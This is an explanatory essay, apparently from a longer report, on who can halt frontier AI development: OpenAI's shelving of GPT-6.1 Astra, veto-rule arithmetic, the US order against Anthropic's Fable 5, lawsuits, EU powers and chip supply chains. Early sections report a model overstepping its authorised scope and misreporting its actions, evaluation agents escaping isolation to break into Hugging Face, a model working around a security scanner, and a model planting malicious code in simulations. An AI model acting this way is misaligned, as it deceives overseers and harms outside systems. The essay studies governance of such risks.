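OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor. They tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions. The two faults are worse together because a model that oversteps and then misreports what it did is harder to catch.

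The Preparedness Framework has no separate threshold for either fault. Deception matters mainly when the advisers judge whether a model with dangerous abilities has strong enough safeguards. A company that checked only whether a model crossed a capability threshold could have missed the problem, which is a reason to give someone the discretion to stop a model that passes that check.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, traces the decision to concerns that the company's researchers raised. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against unauthorised behaviour. Jain explained the judgement publicly. Under OpenAI's policy, the final decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated, who could have been Jain. The public accounts don't show which of them decided, what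 the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether Kolter's committee took part.

These accounts fit a simple explanation, in which safety staff advised against release and the leadership agreed. Nothing in them suggests that several people each had a veto and the most pessimistic one used it. The case is therefore poor evidence of the curse, though it shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a finished model.

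The block was also short. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned launch of its predecessor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's protections: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and further safeguards at public release. The company acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

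It is hard to say whether the block was a mistake. While GPT-6.1 was shelved, people kept using GPT-6 Astra, which had problems of its own. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The block's benefit was therefore the difference in harm between the two versions over a few weeks, which nobody has measured.

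### Stopping a model before its release

A veto over a model's release can come too late to prevent harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People inside OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation but chose not to. Not For Private Gain reports that on June 27, OpenAI staff traced suspicious behaviour by agents to this test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

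The company then became much more willing to stop. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on August 28. Separately, OpenAI stopped its own staff from using a new model after incidents such as the model deliberately working around a security scanner.

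OpenAI also made pausing the default when its staff are unsure. If an automated monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively rule out a real violation within 30 minutes. The rule will probably cause some needless pauses, but the teams can restart the work once they have checked it, so a pause is much less disruptive than abandoning a model.

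OpenAI's willingness to hold back also depends on its competitors, who can continue without it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than its rival. One company's mistaken release can thus weaken another's reasons for holding back. Rival labs could instead coordinate a voluntary pause, which Altman discussed at a staff meeting described in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI's charter goes further, promising that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI first, and will help it instead.

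### How separate are the two vetoes?

OpenAI can release a model only if the chief executive decides to and the committee does not object. In the bell-curve example, two veto holders with independent errors block 29% of projects worth 1 and let through 2.5% of projects worth −1. A single decision-maker blocks 15.9% of the former and lets through 15.9% of the latter.

The chief executive and the committee are unlikely to make independent errors, since they rely on much of the same evidence from the same staff. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two together block about 25% of the good projects and let through about 6% of the bad ones. The committee can do better still by asking questions before it decides, as Kolter said it does. It also usually knows that the leadership wants to proceed and can take that into account.

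The committee's lack of independence may be a bigger problem than needless vetoes. In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain found that every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The 2025 agreements give OpenAI a year from the restructuring to appoint a second director who serves only the nonprofit, but after ten months it had not named one. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they had their own staff.

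In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If their findings reach the committee directly, its judgement will depend less on what management tells it, and its decisions can improve without giving anyone else a veto.

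### When insiders lean towards release

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one to decide. OpenAI had to drop the model just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Any company gains from having the best model on the market, and trailing companies have strong reasons to rush. If this pressure makes everyone inside a company overrate its models, adding more insiders to a simple majority vote won't remove the bias.

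A shared bias can change which voting rule is best. Suppose five insiders vote on projects, half worth 1 and half worth −1, and approving a bad project is as harmful as blocking a good one. Their individual errors are independent, but commercial pressure raises all their estimates by the same amount. The table gives the share of decisions the group gets wrong.

| How much everyone overrates a project | Simple majority | Four of five must approve | All five must approve |
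|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 9.2% | 28.9% |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 14.8% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 9.6% | 7.0% |

If no one is biased, simple majority is easily the best rule. If everyone overrates each project by 0.5, requiring four approvals is better. If they overrate it by 1, unanimity is best, even though starting a bad project is no worse in this example than blocking a good one. With that much bias, majority rule would approve half of the bad projects.

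This supports a stricter rule only if the bias exists and is fairly large. A company that required unanimity to counter a bias its staff didn't have would get 28.9% of its decisions wrong instead of 3.1%. A company can also be under pressure to hold a model back. Beaumont notes that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was facing new demands for accountability. Jackson adds that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to be careful.

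One independent veto may be a better safeguard than unanimous approval from insiders. Suppose a chief executive who overrates every project by 1 decides alone. He blocks 2.3% of the good projects and lets through 50% of the bad ones. If an unbiased committee with independent errors can overrule him, the two together block 17.8% of the good projects and let through 7.9% of the bad ones. If the committee shares his bias, 25% of the bad projects get through. This difference is the practical argument for having directors who serve only the nonprofit.

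The chief executive's bias also reduces how much the committee should learn from his approval. If he were unbiased, his approval would exactly balance one unfavourable judgement by the committee. If he overrates every project by 1, he is only about twice as likely to approve a good project as a bad one. The committee's doubts should then prevail, because even after his approval the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that the project is bad.

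An objection from someone with that bias toward approval is much stronger evidence that a project is bad. She rejects half of the bad projects but only 2.3% of the good ones, so her objection makes a project about 22 times as likely to be bad as good. If OpenAI's staff were under pressure to release GPT-6.1 in time for October, their decision to reject it deserves more trust than the same decision from a critic who opposes every release.

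## Can a government or a court stop a frontier model?

A government can stop a frontier model if it has authority over the company that runs it. In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a single letter, and within hours the company withdrew its two newest models from all customers worldwide. Anthropic and its rivals kept developing other models. Plaintiffs have since asked courts to order much broader halts, but by mid-November no judge had ruled.

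### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

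The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an order about foreign nationals had become a "global kill switch".

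The department used an "is informed" letter. American law requires a licence to export some sensitive technology, and the department can use such a letter to tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Officials had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

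Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

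It is doubtful that either ground covers what the department did. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but someone who uses Fable 5 receives the model's answers, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which the department had treated as a service outside the export rules. Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions to the same effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

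The government could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay disputes this because skilled engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and he thinks some of a model's answers might qualify.

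A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order, which Anthropic had by then been obeying for eleven days. A block takes effect when the company complies, so even an unlawful one can last until a court rules.

### Was the block a mistake?

The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks says a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials considered the problem serious and asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

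Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used other models, at least one of them outside American control.

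Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. But the company says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. Amazon's report was about Fable 5, though there was a better case for caution about Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

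The government's motives are also in doubt. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, which led some people to suspect that the company was a target. If officials wanted to punish Anthropic, the curse doesn't explain the block. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, which suggests that the government's worries went beyond one company.

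Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It argued that developers probably can't make a model's safeguards impossible to get around, so new releases would essentially stop across the industry if every narrow bypass justified a recall. The arithmetic of the veto form supports this. If a hundred outside teams test a model and each has a 3% chance of finding some minor bypass, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. Even if every team describes its discovery accurately, it would be a mistake to treat any such discovery as enough to stop the model, because that would in effect give each team a veto.

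Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to measure how serious a bypass is. The score would depend on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could discover the technique. Officials could then reserve recalls for bypasses that score highly, just as a veto holder should save her veto for strong objections.

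### How the models returned

The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. Tech Policy Press reports that the letter also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model. Fortune (2026) called the letter a partial clearance because Fable 5 remained restricted. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, nineteen days after Anthropic withdrew it.

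In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the department, particularly regarding foreign users.

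At the same time, Anthropic announced that it would give the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Most of these commitments could make future models safer, so they don't look like concessions to a hold-out. Anthropic also presented them as partly a continuation of earlier work. Still, a company is in a poor position to refuse such requests when the government has just switched off its main product, and computing power is valuable to an agency for any purpose.

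The order restricted who could use two models but did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed on sale throughout. The ban on access by foreign employees came closest to affecting development, and Rozenshtein warned that it could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still unavailable, and by September Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.1. The government therefore had a veto over the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since no one else could offer them, but it did not block Anthropic's research or the rest of the field.

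### When a voluntary review isn't voluntary

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the much gentler Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before they give other trusted partners access. A classified test of cyber abilities determines which models the order covers. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The research service warned that a major developer could decline to take part.

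The order does not formally give the government a veto. An article in Just Security argues that it could not have created one, because courts would quickly strike down a compulsory scheme that had no basis in statute.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that a licensing system has arisen anyway. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, although Altman called this "bad news". On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing system, but argues that together they do because every company now knows what might happen if it refuses.

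The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June, before OpenAI had its approval. The argument is persuasive about large American companies. OpenAI delayed its launch without a legal order, while Fable 5 was still unavailable and nobody outside the government knew when it would return. But OpenAI also wanted a good working relationship with the government and might have agreed anyway, which makes its compliance weaker evidence of a threat.

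The administration reportedly finished the details of the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, found that the framework was still not public in October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, again without public rules. He did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether blocking them was wise.

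Secrecy also makes it harder for veto holders to correct for the curse. A company's safety committee, for example, should be more willing to approve a model it has doubts about if a careful government reviewer must also approve it. But if the committee can't find out whether the government will test the model, or for what, it doesn't know how much to rely on that review.

### A request to stop cryptography research

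In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency that makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei reports that the companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear was that China might steal the work.

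VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. The NSA has since disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Even if the reports are accurate, they describe a request that a company could refuse. The request would be a veto only if refusing it led to an order or penalty that made continuing impossible, and nobody has reported such a threat.

An enforceable order would not have stopped the field either. OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in some current encryption, so others probably can too, including academics and foreign laboratories that the NSA can't direct. A pause by the leading companies could still give everyone time to adopt newer encryption that those weaknesses don't affect. But it could also leave the NSA knowing more about the weaknesses than the people who need to repair them. The agency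 breaks foreign codes as part of its work, so it is not a neutral judge of who should have that knowledge.

### Should governments have a formal power to block?

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to stop a frontier model, but objected to how it had stopped Fable 5. A few days before the letter arrived, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power "to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On June 12 Anthropic repeated that the government should have this power, but through a statute, with a transparent process based on technical facts.

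Under Amodei's proposal, a company could release a model unless the government stopped it, whereas a licence requirement makes the company wait until the government approves it. The difference matters most when officials are slow, understaffed or unable to agree, because their inaction allows a release under the proposal and prevents one under a licence requirement. The June letter imposed a licence requirement, so Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the department acted. A fixed deadline, like the 30 days in the voluntary review, would limit how long inaction could block a model.

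OpenAI complied with the approval process but disliked it. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) quotes the company saying the process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can suspend a company's main product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen. It argues that Congress should pass a law, since a later president can easily undo executive measures.

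The James Madison Institute warns of a different abuse. If a company can't earn money from a model until the White House approves it, officials can demand concessions in return, at first perhaps for the public good and later to control what the model may say. This is the hold-out problem, except that officials may demand political obedience instead of money. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee, but not the other's, access to the newest model before an election. He still thinks Congress may need to give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

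Court review can reduce the harm from a biased authority, but a court can also mistakenly release bad models. In the earlier bell-curve example, suppose a sole authority dislikes one company and undervalues all its models by 1. It blocks 50% of that company's good models, compared with 15.9% of other companies'. If an unbiased court with independent errors can lift any block, only 7.9% of the disliked company's good models stay blocked, but the share of its bad models that are released rises from 2.3% to 17.8%. For companies that the authority judges fairly, that share rises from 15.9% to 29%.

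The court can only remove blocks, so stopping a model now takes two decisions, one by the authority to block it and one by the court to let the block stand. Requiring both may be too dangerous if a bad model could cause a catastrophe. Judges could instead lift a block only when the authority had clearly erred or acted for improper reasons, which would let more of its honest judgements stand.

Some members of Congress want a power to stop models that are already running. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. A kill switch might help in an emergency, but it could stop only the systems it was built into. Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep running a copy without the switch.

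### What could a court stop?

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a California court to stop five leading developers from developing or deploying new AI models. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs argue that the companies are breaking a state law against unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. They rely partly on the companies' own warnings, such as the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly."

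Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including using AI systems to improve themselves, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. A judge could therefore grant much less than a complete halt. Forbidding a company to deploy agents that break into other people's systems would be easier than forbidding work on superintelligence, because the judge would first have to define superintelligence clearly enough for a company to follow the order. The companies may also argue that an order against publishing a model restricts free speech.

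Even a complete victory would not stop the field. An injunction would bind the five defendants and those acting for them, but not Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, or American companies outside the case, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Raschka measured a three-month lag for the best Chinese open-weight model, so if all five defendants stopped, the others could probably catch up with today's public frontier within months. Progress beyond that frontier might well be slower.

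Lawsuits can also affect a company before a judge rules. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI spokesperson said that after Florida's filing the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI had already paused some training in the summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

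Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. If many state courts could each halt a company's work everywhere, they could produce the curse. Plaintiffs who can choose among courts would make this worse by seeking the judge most likely to agree with them. But higher courts can lift a trial judge's order, whereas no one can overrule a permanent member of the Security Council. An appeal removes much of the danger if it is quick enough. Fable 5 was back only eight days after the customer's suit, so an ordinary appeal would be little help against a block that short.

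Courts might also stop companies from slowing down. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. If a court forbade such an agreement, each company could still pause alone, but none could rely on a promise from the others to do the same. A single court could veto a coordinated pause among American companies, even though it couldn't veto AI development worldwide.

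### What the European Commission can restrict

The European Union has the kind of written law that critics of the June order want. Article 93 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from August 2, 2026.

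The Act calls such a measure a "request", but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's request is therefore much closer to a veto than the NSA's. A very rich company could still pay the fine, at least for a while, though openly defying the Commission would put its other European business at risk.

The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but an American company could go on selling it elsewhere. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission can't use Article 93 to stop a training run. After AI agents hacked outside organisations in 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those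 incidents.

### Several governments and one model

The curse arises among several governments only if each can stop a model everywhere. Suppose a company wants to sell a model in five countries, and each government independently misjudges it 15.9% of the time. The result depends on whether the company can still sell the model in some of those countries when others block it.

| How the five governments' decisions combine | Good models that reach nobody | Bad models that reach somebody |
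|---|---|---|
| The company must launch everywhere or nowhere | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| The company launches only if at least four governments approve | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| Each government decides only for its own market | 0.01% | 57.8% |

The first row is the veto form, which could arise if a company can't separate one country's customers from another's, as Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans. A company can usually determine a customer's location more easily than their nationality, so a European restriction is less likely to remove a model from the whole world. The second row could describe a company that would lose money if two large markets refused its model. That rule follows from the company's costs, and no government planned it.

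In the third row, a refusal affects only one country, so people in each market miss 15.9% of the good models, the same share as if theirs were the only government. But if a model helps criminals attack computers anywhere in the world, one government's approval may expose all the other countries. For harms that cross borders like this, separate national decisions produce the action form of the curse, in which the most optimistic government decides for everyone.

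A company's home government has more power over it than the government of a country where it only sells its models. The US government can stop Anthropic, Google or OpenAI from offering a model anywhere, as it did with Fable 5. If one official or department makes that decision, the curse doesn't apply, and the dangers are ordinary error and abuse of power. The curse could still apply if several agencies must each agree. Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable 5 and "to ensure alignment across the US Government", which may mean that other agencies had to be satisfied too.

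Neither the American nor the Chinese government can veto frontier development worldwide by itself, because if it restricted its own companies, the other country's companies could continue. If both governments restricted their companies, they could stop most of today's leading developers. A country with no frontier developer of its own has much less power. It can refuse an American model, but it can't keep one available after the American government orders the company to withdraw it.

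## Can a chip supplier or its home country stop AI development?

A chip supplier could stop most of the growth in AI's computing power, but not AI development itself. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. If either company stopped all sales, or its government blocked them, developers could keep using the chips they already had, and China could keep making some of its own.

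### From lithography machine to data centre

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also make fairly advanced chips, but with more steps and more waste. Contract chipmakers such as TSMC use these machines to make processors designed by companies such as Nvidia. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly. Firms such as Dell then build the processors into servers for data centres.

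The table gives the main suppliers at each step. The chipmaking shares are estimates by the research firm TrendForce for the second quarter of 2026, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and 蘇's Taiwanese news report *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). The memory shares are for the same quarter and come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The ownership figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025.

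| Step | Main suppliers or owners | Home governments |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML 100% | Netherlands |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan, South Korea, China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, United States |
| AI processor design | Nvidia, Google (with Broadcom), Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, China |
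| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together 71% | United States |

TSMC's 72.5% share understates its hold on AI chips, because the figure includes old and simple chips. For the same reason, SMIC's share is a poor measure of China's ability to make AI processors. SMIC's revenue grew 20% in the quarter, but largely from parts for personal computers and supporting chips for AI servers.

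A government can also control sales of chips made outside its borders. American export law covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this rule still applies to advanced AI chips sent anywhere in the world. The United States can therefore restrict sales of processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

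### Which supplier could nobody replace?

Nvidia does not have a real veto, because some of its largest customers have other chips. Google designs its own AI processors with Broadcom. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of these processors doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and had as much computing power as two million of Nvidia's H100 chips. But TSMC makes both Google's and Nvidia's processors, so a company that uses Google's instead of Nvidia's still depends on TSMC.

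Developers can also replace a single memory maker, at least in part. SK Hynix was late with its newest memory in 2026 after technical problems delayed customers' approval, and Samsung gained market share. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports the investment firm Bernstein's estimate that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of high-bandwidth memory in the third quarter and SK Hynix sold $7.6 billion.

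South Korea's government has more power than either company alone, because the two companies together supply 83% of this memory. If the government stopped their exports, Micron could not soon fill the gap. Counterpoint expects the main new memory plants to start production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). In the meantime, Micron's memory would go to whoever paid most. An embargo would thus stop many developers from expanding, but probably not the richest.

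TSMC is much harder to replace. Samsung also makes advanced chips, but its contract business earned $3.3 billion in the second quarter, compared with TSMC's $40 billion. TSMC's advanced factories are already full, and a new one takes years to build.

ASML's EUV machines have no substitute, but a refusal to sell more would take effect slowly because TSMC could keep making chips on the machines it already has. TSMC would be unable to expand, and its output would fall sooner if ASML also withheld spare parts and repairs. In general, the suppliers furthest from the data centre are the hardest to replace, but their refusal takes the longest to affect developers.

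China is trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even then, it may take years to go from making a few chips to supplying a large factory.

Huawei designs its own AI processors, called Ascend, which SMIC can make with older ASML machines. This supply chain needs neither TSMC nor EUV, but it is still small. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's Ascend data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

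### How long the installed chips would last

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI processors with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million were in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than four million.

No supplier can take these chips back, so if supply halted, computing power would stop growing but developers could still train models. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total in use grows at the same rate, then at the end of a one-year halt the world would have about 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

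The leading developers could keep growing for a while by taking over chips that others use. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI doubled their share of the existing chips, they could keep growing at 2.5 times a year for another nine months. If they took over all 16 million, growth could continue for about 18 months. But they would have to outbid everyone else, including Google and Meta, which own many of the chips and develop frontier models themselves.

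Researchers would also keep finding ways to train better models on the same hardware, and a halt could push them to work harder on this. A total refusal by TSMC would therefore seriously slow AI development, but outsiders might not notice much difference in the models for a year or more.

### American and Dutch controls on China

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and the Netherlands does not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026), the bans now cover practically every machine ASML has launched since 2013.

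The controls have probably slowed China's chip industry, though nobody knows how it would have done without them. Huawei's data centre is small by American standards, and no Chinese company has a significant share of high-bandwidth memory. But Chinese companies prepared for tighter rules. HardverFokusz.hu reports that they spent about $13 billion on DUV machines in 2024 and 2025 and have stockpiled more than 300. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, also raised its share of the world market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research.

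The controls have had less visible effect on China's AI models. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public American model in December 2026. That doesn't prove the controls failed, because Chinese developers can learn from American models and have also used American chips, some of them in data centres outside China.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department, which had used export law against Anthropic's models in June, tried to close that route with a new rule. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to Chinese firms. The threshold for "significant" is the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared that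 buyers would pass them on to China.

Nvidia responded within about a week by telling server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipments to four of those countries, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

#### When both governments must agree

The American and Chinese governments could each block the trade in H200 chips. Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful but older chip, after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, and his government eased the licensing rules in January 2026. But Beijing then restricted imports because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission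 to enter the mainland. Their combined computing power equaled at least 15% of what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had at the end of 2025.

Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. The sale needed approval from both governments, as in the veto form of the curse, but they were judging different questions, since Washington worried about strengthening China and Beijing about depending on America. Neither had much reason to take the other's consent as evidence that the sale was good for the world.

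#### Do the controls shorten their own life?

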